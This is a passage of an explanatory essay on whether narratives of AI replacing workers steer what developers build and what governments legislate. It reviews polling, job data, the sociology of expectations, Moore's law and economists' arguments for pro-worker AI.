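# How public narratives about AI and job loss shape the systems developers build and the policies governments adopt

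## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Public narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) and work are the accounts that executives, politicians, journalists and ordinary people repeat about what AI will do to jobs. The most common is the replacement narrative, in which AI's main effect or purpose is to replace workers. Some economists and sociologists think this narrative helps bring about the replacement it describes, by steering developers toward machines that work without people and governments toward particular laws. Others think the narrative follows from what machines can do, what labour costs and who stands to profit.

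AI executives have themselves contributed to the narrative of job loss. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that both have since retreated from those dates.

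Much of the American public shares the expectation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the share was 81%. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* shows a slower rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, in the share of adults who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Only 30% of employed respondents told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Most of those who expect losses apparently expect them to fall on somebody else, so their belief must draw on more than what they see in their own jobs.

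There are two separate claims about the effects of these narratives. The design claim is that the replacement narrative changes what developers build, because engineers and investors who believe AI's purpose is to replace people will pursue and fund that goal. The policy claim is that the narrative changes what governments do, because voters and legislators who expect mass job loss will support policies that respond to it. Either claim could be true without the other. The two effects could even oppose each other, if frightened legislators taxed automation heavily enough that developers turned to something else.

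The policy claim also needs to specify which policy is meant. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes several American responses to the fear of AI job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a sovereign wealth fund, financed by a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, to share out the gains from automation. The country's largest union federation wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. A narrative may make people want action without leading them to favor any one of these measures.

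### One job, ten tasks, two products

Sociologists use "frame", a related but more precise term than "narrative". In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) use it to mean a schema of interpretation through which people make sense of the world and act in it. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One dispute they map is over what an AI system is, with answers ranging from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike coworker. They suggest that economic models of AI's path should take such frames into account. This proposal comes from theory-building work, and it leaves open whether a frame ever changed a product.

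A narrative in this sense is broader than a forecast. A forecast, such as the prediction that AI will remove half of entry-level office jobs by a certain year, can be proved wrong when that year arrives. But the narrative that AI exists to do people's work for them can persist however many such forecasts fail.

What the narrative describes is substitution, which means using a machine to do a task that a worker did before. Augmentation means using a machine to let a worker do more, better or new tasks. Both terms apply to tasks, and a job is a bundle of them. Take a claims handler at an insurance company, who

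- records the claim,
- checks that the policy covers it,
- asks for missing papers,
- reads the repair estimate,
- interviews the claimant,
- looks for signs of fraud,
- works out the loss,
- decides what to pay,
- negotiates with claimants who object, and
- writes up the file.

Suppose a language model can do a claims handler's recording, checking, asking, reading, calculating and writing up about as well as the handler can. A software firm could use it to build an automatic settler, which does all six tasks, pays small claims without human review and passes only the disputes to a few remaining staff. The firm could also use the same model to build an adviser, which shows the handler how colleagues settled similar cases and points out oddities in an invoice. With its help, a junior handler could take on the commercial claims that used to go to a specialist. The settler is an example of substitution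 and the adviser of augmentation, although real products usually mix the two. The design claim is that what people at the firm believe about AI affects which product they build, over and above what the model can do and what insurers will pay.

Neither word specifies how many handlers keep their jobs. Suppose an insurer has 20 handlers who each settle 40 claims a week, or 800 in total. If the adviser doubles their speed, the insurer needs only 10 handlers for the same 800 claims, but it still needs all 20 if it uses its lower costs to win twice as much business. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), treats the net effect on employment as uncertain because AI may replace some workers and also raise demand for labour by making workers more productive.

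Growth theory uses the second term more narrowly. There, "labor-augmenting" technology multiplies effective labour in the production function *Y = F(K, AL)*, where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* the number of workers and *A* the multiplier. Doubling *A* has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. Such technology speeds up existing work and need not create new tasks.

### Four ways to connect a story and an outcome

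If talk of AI replacing workers rises along with actual replacement, and talk of job loss rises along with laws about it, four causal patterns could produce these correlations.

| Pattern | In the claims office | In the legislature | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrative causes the outcome | Managers choose the settler because they believe replacing people is what AI is for | Warnings frighten voters, and legislators respond | People who met the narrative by chance act differently from similar people who did not |
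| The outcome causes the narrative | Insurers dismiss handlers, and reporters write about it | A government passes a tax for other reasons, and ministers defend it with warnings about AI | Talk rises after the event, and most where the event was largest |
| A third factor causes both | A stronger model makes the settler cheap and also prompts the predictions | A recession raises both fear of job loss and spending on the unemployed | The link vanishes among firms or regions with the same technology, wages and unemployment |
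| Each feeds the other | Predictions attract investment, investment improves the settler, and sales of the settler support new predictions | A law makes employers report AI layoffs, and the reports supply the next warnings | A short burst of talk with an outside cause starts changes that continue after the talk has died down |

Robert Shiller's warning that fear of AI job losses could help produce them, which Roytburg reports, belongs in the last row.

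A prediction of job loss that precedes a product does not by itself show that the prediction shaped the product. An executive who has seen an unreleased model may predict the end of claims handling a year before anyone can buy a product that settles claims, in which case the model's capability led to both the prediction and the product. To test whether narratives shape design, researchers therefore need cases in which the narrative varies but the technology stays the same. The cleanest test would be a trial that gives matched teams the same model and budget, gives half of them a brief about replacing claims handlers and the other half a brief about assisting them, and has outsiders judge what each team builds.

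Researchers can run a version of such a trial for the policy claim, called an information experiment. They recruit, say, 2,000 adults and randomly assign half to read a short text forecasting heavy job losses from AI. The rest read something unrelated, or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as whether the government should pay for retraining. If 56% of those who read the forecast say yes and 50% of the others do, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. Because chance alone decided who read the forecast, a layoff in the family or a slump in the region cannot explain the difference.

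The method measures only how one more forecast affects people who have already heard such forecasts for years, and it usually measures this within minutes. It also records what respondents say they want, which doesn't show whether a legislature will enact it.

Repeating an ordinary poll does not rule out other causes in this way. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, taken eleven months apart, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by 5, from 69% to 74%. Fear of job loss may have slightly increased the demand for regulation, but much else about AI changed between the surveys, and a 5-point difference between two samples of this size is close to what sampling error could produce.

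### Feasibility estimates retold as forecasts

Many of the numbers in the replacement narrative began as automatability scores, which are expert estimates of the share of an occupation's tasks that machines could do. These scores don't measure whether any employer would find the machines worth buying.

The best-known case is *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne classified 47% of American workers as being in occupations at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning specialists judged by hand whether 70 occupations were fully automatable. A statistical model then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, using official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one requires. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high-risk, including claims adjusters at 0.98.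 Frey and Osborne wrote that such jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many would actually be lost. Newspapers and politicians nonetheless repeated the figure as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would vanish within twenty years. American payrolls grew by roughly 20 million in the following decade, which is strong evidence against that prediction but little evidence against the paper's claim about which jobs could be automated.

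A newer set of scores has been used in a similar way. In 2023 a team led by OpenAI researchers estimated that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks "exposed" to language models, and that 19% had at least half. A task counted as exposed if access to a tool built on such a model would cut the time it took by at least 50% with no loss of quality. The claims handler therefore gets the same score whether the insurer buys the system that settles claims or the one that advises the handler, so the score can't show whether AI would replace the handler. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), which calls such scores "signals, not forecasts", traced how later policy analyses reused the 2023 scores, often without the limits that the OpenAI-led team had stated. When other researchers applied the same rubric with three 2026 models as judges, average exposure differed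 by a factor of 3.6, which suggests that the scores are less reliable than their wide use implies.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Studies from 2026 find no general loss of work to AI, but they disagree about whether it has hurt young workers. In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The paper presents this gap as descriptive,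 not causal, because it shrinks after adjusting for education and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. But contract terminations had fallen too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. Canadian studies give weaker evidence that AI has hurt young workers. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure, though more weakly for younger workers. The Bank of Canada did find a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, which it attributed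 to difficulty getting hired rather than more frequent layoffs. A later Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI had caused that decline.

Coverage soon changed the meaning of the French result. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026), published the day after the study, had a headline saying that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year, which presented hires that did not take place as jobs that AI had eliminated. The American figure of 19% is easy to misread in the same way. It is the gap between two groups of occupations. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, and 0.89 divided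 by 1.10 is 0.81, or 19% below 1. A reader who takes the 19% for the share of jobs lost will overstate the fall by almost three-quarters.

Public expectations of job loss have thus run well ahead of measured losses, so it is hard to argue that mass layoffs produced the fear. Weaker hiring may still explain some of the fear among young adults. The youngest adults are the most pessimistic group in the Quinnipiac poll, and Gallup found in 2026 that attitudes to AI, including its effect on jobs, had cooled most among young adults. Firms in exposed occupations have also been hiring fewer young people, at least in the American and French data, so their pessimism may accurately reflect the job market. But hiring would also fall without a rise in layoffs if employers had heard the forecasts and held off recruiting until they knew what AI could do.

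## The view that the replacement narrative steers what gets built

People who hold this view argue that the replacement narrative influences which of the technically possible machines get built. Engineers could always build more kinds of machine than anyone will pay for, and nobody can measure in advance how well most of them would work, so investors and managers choose partly by a shared belief about where the technology is heading. The favoured machine attracts money and then skilled people, and after some years it really is better than its rivals, because few people worked on the rivals. The belief matters most at the beginning, when the insurer's automatic claims settler and the adviser for its claims handlers are both still proposals.

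Sociologists developed this argument from studies of bicycles, nuclear reactors and microchips. Some economists have since reached a similar conclusion by asking why firms seem to neglect tools that would make their workers more valuable.

### What a machine is for

In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach they called the social construction of technology. It opposes technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path whatever people say or prefer. Their best-known example is the bicycle. To athletic young men in the 1870s, the high-wheeled bicycle was fast and pleasingly dangerous, while to many women and older men it was a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Each group found different faults in it, and so gave inventors different problems to solve. When the air-filled tyre appeared in 1888, its makers offered it as a cure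 for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it started to win. The dispute ended once racers saw that the tyre made them faster.

On this account, whether a machine "works" depends on what people want it to do. A manager who believes that AI exists to replace claims handlers will count every claim that reaches a human as a failure, and by that measure the adviser fails on every file. But the racers changed their minds because air tyres were faster, and persuasion had not made the tyres faster. The approach leaves room for physical facts, but we cannot tell from a case like this one how much.

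Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim extended the argument from single products to whole countries. They define a sociotechnical imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that a society shares, that its institutions sustain, and that people expect science and technology to bring about. Their 2009 study compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw the state as responsible for containing a dangerous technology, while Korean officials saw nuclear power as a means of national development. American utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978, while South Korea kept building them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the imaginary, because the two countries also differed in construction costs, growth in electricity demand and domestic coal supply.

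### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how shared beliefs about a technology's future direct money, people and research in the present. It owes its central mechanism to Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, who argued that people convert promises into requirements, and that they do so at several connected levels. At the level of a whole culture, the example was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente and Arie Rip later described the conversion as a cycle, and in 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente drew the scattered studies together into a research programme. In the insurance business the cycle might run like this:

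1. A software firm announces that AI will settle insurance claims without people. The promise is vague, and nobody can yet refute it.
2. Insurers, investors and consultants accept it as plausible. It gets a conference session, a budget line and a page in strategy documents, which puts it on the agenda.
3. An insurer issues a tender for a system that settles 80% of motor claims without human contact within two years. The hope has become a requirement, and the engineers must meet it whatever they think of it.
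4. The firm hires people who know how to remove human steps from a process. It collects records of what handlers paid, and none of how they reasoned. A team that wants to build the adviser has neither staff nor data, and it has to explain why its product scores zero against the 80% target.
5. Results come in. If the system settles only half the claims, its promoters lower the figure, move the date or blame the data, and the cycle starts again from a revised promise.

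The argument depends mostly on the promise being written into the tender. After that, the engineers' private opinions hardly matter. Even the insurer doesn't have to believe the promise, as long as it fears that its competitors do and will soon have lower costs.

In a 2012 article, van Lente listed ways an accepted expectation helps the people who work under it. They can justify their spending by pointing to it, they know which of many possible experiments to try next, and they can count on suppliers and customers to prepare for the same future. People who work on something else lack these advantages, so funding one option makes the others harder to pursue, even when nobody has decided against them.

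### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled each year. He predicted that this would continue for another decade, reaching about 65,000 components. In 1975 he lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. At this stage Moore's law was an observation and a forecast based on it.

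Moore's law became a requirement when the chip industry began to plan by it. Making smaller transistors takes new lenses, new light sources, purer chemicals and new inspection tools. These come from different companies, and each wastes its money if the others are late. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the Semiconductor Industry Association therefore used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Firms, investors and governments could then plan for the same dates. By 2001 an international roadmap ran as far as 2016, although its experts expected most known techniques to approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years. Its tables listed the dimensions that chips should reach each year and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, so suppliers knew which problems to solve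 and by when. Intel, then the largest chipmaker, committed to the same pace, alternating between new manufacturing processes and new chip designs.

In 1996 Moore called his forecast "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace. For decades he was too embarrassed to use the name "Moore's law". In an interview quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (2023), he said he relaxed about it once the law had come close to driving the industry rather than merely recording its progress. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* treats Moore's law as by far the most successful case of matching technical progress to past promises.

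The expectation also discouraged alternatives. Suppose investors expect ordinary processors to double in speed every two years. An inventor proposes a special-purpose chip that is four times as fast as today's processors but needs four years to reach the market. A sensible investor declines, because ordinary processors are expected to be just as fast by then. If enough investors reason this way, the special-purpose chip never gets the money that might have kept it ahead.

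Firms had good reason to shrink transistors even without Moore's law, because for most of the period smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. In the obituary, Van Gerven asks whether Moore set the improvement in motion or whether it would have come anyway. Belief in the law also could not maintain the pace once shrinking became harder and more expensive. Intel lengthened its two-year cycle in 2016, and the international roadmap ended at about the same time. The shared timetable most likely synchronised firms that already wanted to move in the same direction, and probably made them faster. That would not be enough to support the design claim about AI, which is that a shared belief can decide between two directions.

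Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, extend the comparison to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and may speed development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. They add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so many of them may be wrong in the same way at once. They argue by analogy and do not measure the size of the effect. But anyone who treats AGI by this definition as the industry's next milestone measures progress by AI's ability to do people's work, much as the roadmap measured it by the width of a line on a chip.

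### The car that a child born in 2003 did not drive

Moore's law is a poor test of whether promises influence what gets built, because it came true for decades. Anyone who starts with a successful technology and looks back will find people who predicted it, and can easily credit the prediction with the success. Critics within the field have made this complaint. A fair test must also include promises that had strong backing but failed.

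The hydrogen car is such a case. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen research so that a child born that year might have a hydrogen car as a first car. Several of the world's largest carmakers also had fuel-cell programmes. By the end of 2019, when that child would have turned sixteen, Americans had bought or leased fewer than 10,000 hydrogen cars and well over a million plug-in cars. Presidential support, corporate money and wide publicity had not made fuel cells cheap or created a widespread network of hydrogen stations, while batteries had become far less expensive.

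Sociologists of expectations have two answers. The first is that they do study disappointments. *Competing expectations*, a thesis on the hydrogen car, examines how firms and governments choose between technologies still far from their best, and concludes that the outcome depends on expected future performance. *Biomass boom or bubble?* follows advanced biomass gasification, a way of turning plant matter into fuel gas, before and after its hype, with particular attention to how expectations disappear. *Comparing technological hype cycles*, by van Lente, Spitters and Peine, covers internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, whose fortunes differed widely. Even the race for high-definition television had losers, since Europe gave up its own analogue standard in the year van Lente's thesis appeared.

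They also answer that a promise can redirect effort without coming true. In 2002 the Bush administration closed a federal programme for highly efficient cars, many of them hybrids, and replaced it with one centred on hydrogen fuel cells. The promise of hydrogen cars changed what engineers worked on for years, though hardly any drivers ever got one.

The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. If promises direct developers' effort whether or not they come true, the replacement narrative might fill the market with bad software for settling claims and leave the claims handlers in their jobs. The reply also needs a measure of how strong a promise was before anyone knew the result, because otherwise both success and failure count as confirmation.

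### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, has a vocabulary that keeps these outcomes apart. Performativity is the capacity of a description or theory to change the thing it describes, and in work published in 2006 MacKenzie distinguished several grades of it. Applied to the claims office, they are:

- **Generic performativity:** people use the description. Managers compare claims systems by the number of handlers each would replace.
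- **Effective performativity:** the use makes a difference. The insurer buys a different system from the one it would otherwise have bought.
- **Barnesian performativity**, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: the use makes the world more like the description. The system does replace handlers.
- **Counterperformativity:** the use makes the world less like the description. Experienced handlers hear that their occupation is finished and leave, trainees stay away, nobody is left to correct the system's mistakes, and the insurer has to offer higher pay to hire handlers again.

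MacKenzie's own example is the formula for pricing stock options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, market prices differed noticeably from the formula. Then traders began carrying printed sheets of prices calculated from it and buying whatever looked cheap by comparison, and over the following years market prices moved close to the formula. The same body of theory also led to portfolio insurance, which required large investors to sell as the market fell. In October 1987 many of them sold together. MacKenzie argues that this may have deepened the crash, which was so large that it was practically impossible under the theory. Traders have priced in the danger of another crash ever since, and option prices have fitted the original formula less well. Use of the theory may therefore have helped to weaken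 the fit that it had improved over the previous decade.

In these terms, the hydrogen promise was effective but never Barnesian. The claim that narratives shape what developers build requires only effective performativity. The popular phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" implies Barnesian performativity, which is much harder to show because the machine must also succeed and employers must want it.

### Which stories about work technologists tell

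Two studies apply these ideas to the future of work. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, Vicsek (2020) argues that the dominant positions in the expert debate treat technology as the thing that acts, divide into hopeful and fearful camps, and hide how uncertain the outcome is. According to Vicsek, these positions help close off alternative futures by making some conversations possible and hindering others. While experts dispute whether AI will take a tenth of all jobs or half of them, few people ask which kind of AI anyone should build. The argument is plausible, but it comes from interpreting published positions, and Vicsek does not identify a developer who dropped a project because of them.

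*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) also assumes that narratives affect how AI is designed, used and regulated, and focuses on criticising the narratives themselves. It cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 of reading every day that computers would soon take over people's jobs. This narrative is much older than machines able to do most of that work, so it cannot simply have followed from what machines could do. For several decades, it also did little by itself to bring such machines about.

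A team based at KU Leuven in Belgium went further and asked who tells which story. For their study, Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers, in *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, analysed 485 Belgian press articles from 2015 to 2021 and surveyed 570 people from the groups that featured in them. They found seven narratives:

- Dataism,
- Exterminism,
- Re/Upskilling,
- Augmentation,
- the Singularity,
- Job Destruction, and
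- Work Deintensification, a future of shorter hours, often with a basic income.

Job Destruction was one of the less common narratives, and the articles mostly presented it as bad but unlikely. The researchers still judged it to be the master narrative, because whether a speaker believed it best predicted everything else the speaker said. Nearly every discussion of it cited Frey and Osborne's estimate, usually reduced to the 47% headline figure.

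Technology and innovation experts appeared in 38% of the articles, more than any other group, and policymakers in only 9%. The technologists mostly said that AI would augment workers, and they dismissed the fear of mass job loss, while authors and journalists warned of it. In the survey, technology experts also believed in augmentation more strongly than the other groups did, and they were the most optimistic and the least resistant to change. Authors and journalists gave the highest ratings to Job Destruction.

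This counts against the idea that engineers build replacements because they believe in replacement, since at least in Belgium, the people closest to the technology believed something else. However, Dries and colleagues did not study what these experts went on to build, and their articles predate ChatGPT. They also found that technology experts were more inclined than others to expect a future with less work, and that several prominent ones favoured a basic income to make up for lost wages. "Augmentation", as the experts used the word, could evidently include a large fall in the amount of work people do. Van Lente's cycle also does not depend on what engineers believe. An engineer who hopes to help claims handlers will still build a system that settles claims itself if the tender requires one.

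### The Turing Trap and the Panama Canal

The economists who take this side believe there is a choice about what kind of technology to build. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the American payroll study of young workers, named their worry in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap". Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to call a machine intelligent if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's, and Brynjolfsson thinks that imitating people has been too attractive a goal ever since. A machine that imitates a worker can replace that worker. The trap is that as such machines spread, workers lose the bargaining power they need to insist on another kind of technology. Workers whom machines augment remain indispensable, so they can claim a share of what the machines produce.

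Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation is an unambitious aim. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, such as herding sheep, making pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate, and that policymakers encourage automation through a tax system that favours machines over labour. Joshua Gans and others dispute the distinction between automation and augmentation, arguing that a tool that automates one person's task often augments somebody else.

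In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give ideas a larger role. They argue that the direction of technology depends on the vision of the people who control it, and that a vision prevails when its holders have the standing to persuade others. Their leading example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the promoter of the Suez Canal. In 1879 he persuaded a congress in Paris that the Panama Canal should run at sea level, without locks, as Suez did. The congress passed over a plan by the French engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay for locks and an artificial lake. Lesseps raised the money from many small investors. About 22,000 people died, most of them from disease, and the company collapsed in 1889. The canal that the United States opened in 1914 has locks and an artificial lake, as Lépinay had proposed.

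Panama is better evidence for the design claim than Moore's law. The delegates knew of a workable alternative, but chose the worse design because of the prestige of an earlier success. But Panama is a single episode, which Acemoglu and Johnson chose because it was so striking, and the vision failed within ten years because of the country's mountains. They think that the pursuit of machines that can outdo people at everything has a similar hold on the AI industry today.

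### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the fullest economic version of this view in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because controllers need years of training and guards need at most three days. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore classify technologies by how they affect the value of expertise.

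| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises or falls | Roughly unchanged | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls | Roughly unchanged | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
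| Expertise-leveling | A device that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for established experts | Rises or falls | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises | Yes |

Better tools can raise or lower what an hour's work brings in, depending on how far prices fall. If an electrician installs twice as much cable in an hour and the price per metre falls by 30%, an hour's work brings in 1.4 times as much as before. If the price falls by 60%, it brings in 0.8 times as much. New tasks carry less of this risk because they create demand for knowledge that few people have yet. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

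They illustrate the scheme with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, of whom the United States had 161,000 in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct an untrained person through each repair, until robots can take over the physical work as well. Planes may well cost less to maintain, but airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics, so wages fall even if the number of jobs does not. The AMT Assistant (AMT is short for the mechanics' job title) suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. It helps mechanics tackle rare and difficult faults, but it also lets novices do work that used to require senior mechanics, who may be worse off as a result. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with few established workers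 to undercut.

By this standard, the claims adviser is less beneficial than the word "augmentation" suggests. It levels expertise by letting junior handlers take on commercial claims, which exposes the specialists to new competition. A tool that enabled handlers to assess a kind of loss that nobody insures today would be closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind.

The real examples that Acemoglu and colleagues give bear more directly on narratives. Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners built by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs disabled people, explains each task, suggests a product for a stubborn stain and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use similar technology, and attribute the difference to intention. If so, what the makers think a tool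 is for can matter a good deal even when the engineering is nearly the same. But the researchers also admit that they cannot tell which design works better, or whether employers will find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex, in which case the makers' intention would soon stop mattering.

Another example comes from food delivery in China, where couriers often have to telephone customers to get into a building. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and received worse reviews. In 2024 developers at one platform noticed this and added a simple tool that turns speech into text and text into speech. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with impaired hearing, who tended to have more experience, then outperformed the others. Speech conversion had been common on smartphones for years before anyone at the platform thought to use it this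 way.

### Why firms might neglect tools that help workers

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that such tools are scarcer than they should be. They concede that the tools may be scarce simply because they do not work or are less profitable than the alternatives. They think otherwise because an automatic system must be almost faultless before it can run unattended, while a tool that advises people can be useful even if it is often wrong. That argument weakens as AI systems become more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues also offer three other explanations for the scarcity.

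**Misaligned incentives.** Developers build what employers buy, and an employer can profit from automation that makes the business as a whole less productive. Suppose a team of claims handlers brings in $100,000 a week and earns $60,000, although its members could get only $40,000 elsewhere. Economists call the extra $20,000 a rent. The owners keep the remaining $40,000. Software that settled the claims for $45,000 and brought in $95,000 would leave the owners with $50,000. They would gain $10,000 but the handlers would lose $20,000, so the two groups together would be $10,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents. A firm in conflict with its union has another motive to automate, since a tool that makes workers more valuable also gives them more bargaining power.

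Path dependence favours automation. The leading AI companies already know how to make automation software and sell it to large businesses, and their staff, products and sales methods suit that market. Start-ups that build on their platforms or hope to be bought by them have reason to follow. A tool for workers may need years of investment before it can compete with automation that is ready for sale. This resembles the fourth step of van Lente's cycle, in which the favoured option gets the staff and the data.

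**Ideology.** Acemoglu and colleagues write that AI researchers are in the grip of a vision that makes AGI their highest goal. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 1955 funding proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" set out to simulate human intelligence. Five years later, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider offered a different ideal. He hoped for a close partnership in which people and computers would think together as neither could alone. Acemoglu and colleagues want to revive that ideal.

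Belief in AGI can also discourage the alternative, much as Moore's law discouraged special-purpose chips. A company that expects AI to do everything a claims handler does within three years has no reason to spend two of them building a tool to advise the handler. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that AGI is near. The expectation is still enough to deter investment, even if it proves wrong.

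They put less weight on ideology than the phrase "pervasive pro-automation ideology" in their abstract might suggest. They name incentives first, and they introduce the influence of the AGI vision with the words "we suspect". They say that ideology does not ultimately determine which technologies are feasible, only where firms, researchers and funders direct their efforts. They add that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change a scientific field's ideology, and none of their nine policy proposals is aimed directly at doing so. The proposals would instead change what is profitable to build, through public purchasing, research grants, taxes, competition law and similar measures.

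It is uncertain whether there is a shortage of AI tools for workers at all. Acemoglu and colleagues write that no authoritative estimates exist of how investment in AI divides between automation and tools for workers, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. Even a reliable figure would not distinguish between the three causes, since each would lead to too many systems that settle claims and too few that advise claims handlers. For example, an insurer that automates to capture its handlers' rents would buy the system that settles claims even if nobody had ever told it that AI exists to replace people.

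## The view that narratives follow capability and cost

The opposing view is that most automation happens without any theory about what AI is for. On this view, companies replace workers with machines once the machines can do the work for less, and executives who see this coming talk about it. If so, the replacement narrative mostly describes work that machines will soon do more cheaply, and a different narrative would change little.

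Technological determinists hold the strongest form of this view, that the path of technology is largely fixed. Most economists on this side claim only that developers and employers respond to prices, which governments can change. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the wider debate about determinism to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society feudal lords and the steam-mill gives it industrial capitalists. Marx was writing about what technology does to a society, while the dispute over AI and jobs is about the claim that societies have little control over which technologies they get.

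### Mechanize and the stream in the valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the determinist case with little qualification in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and they argue that any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

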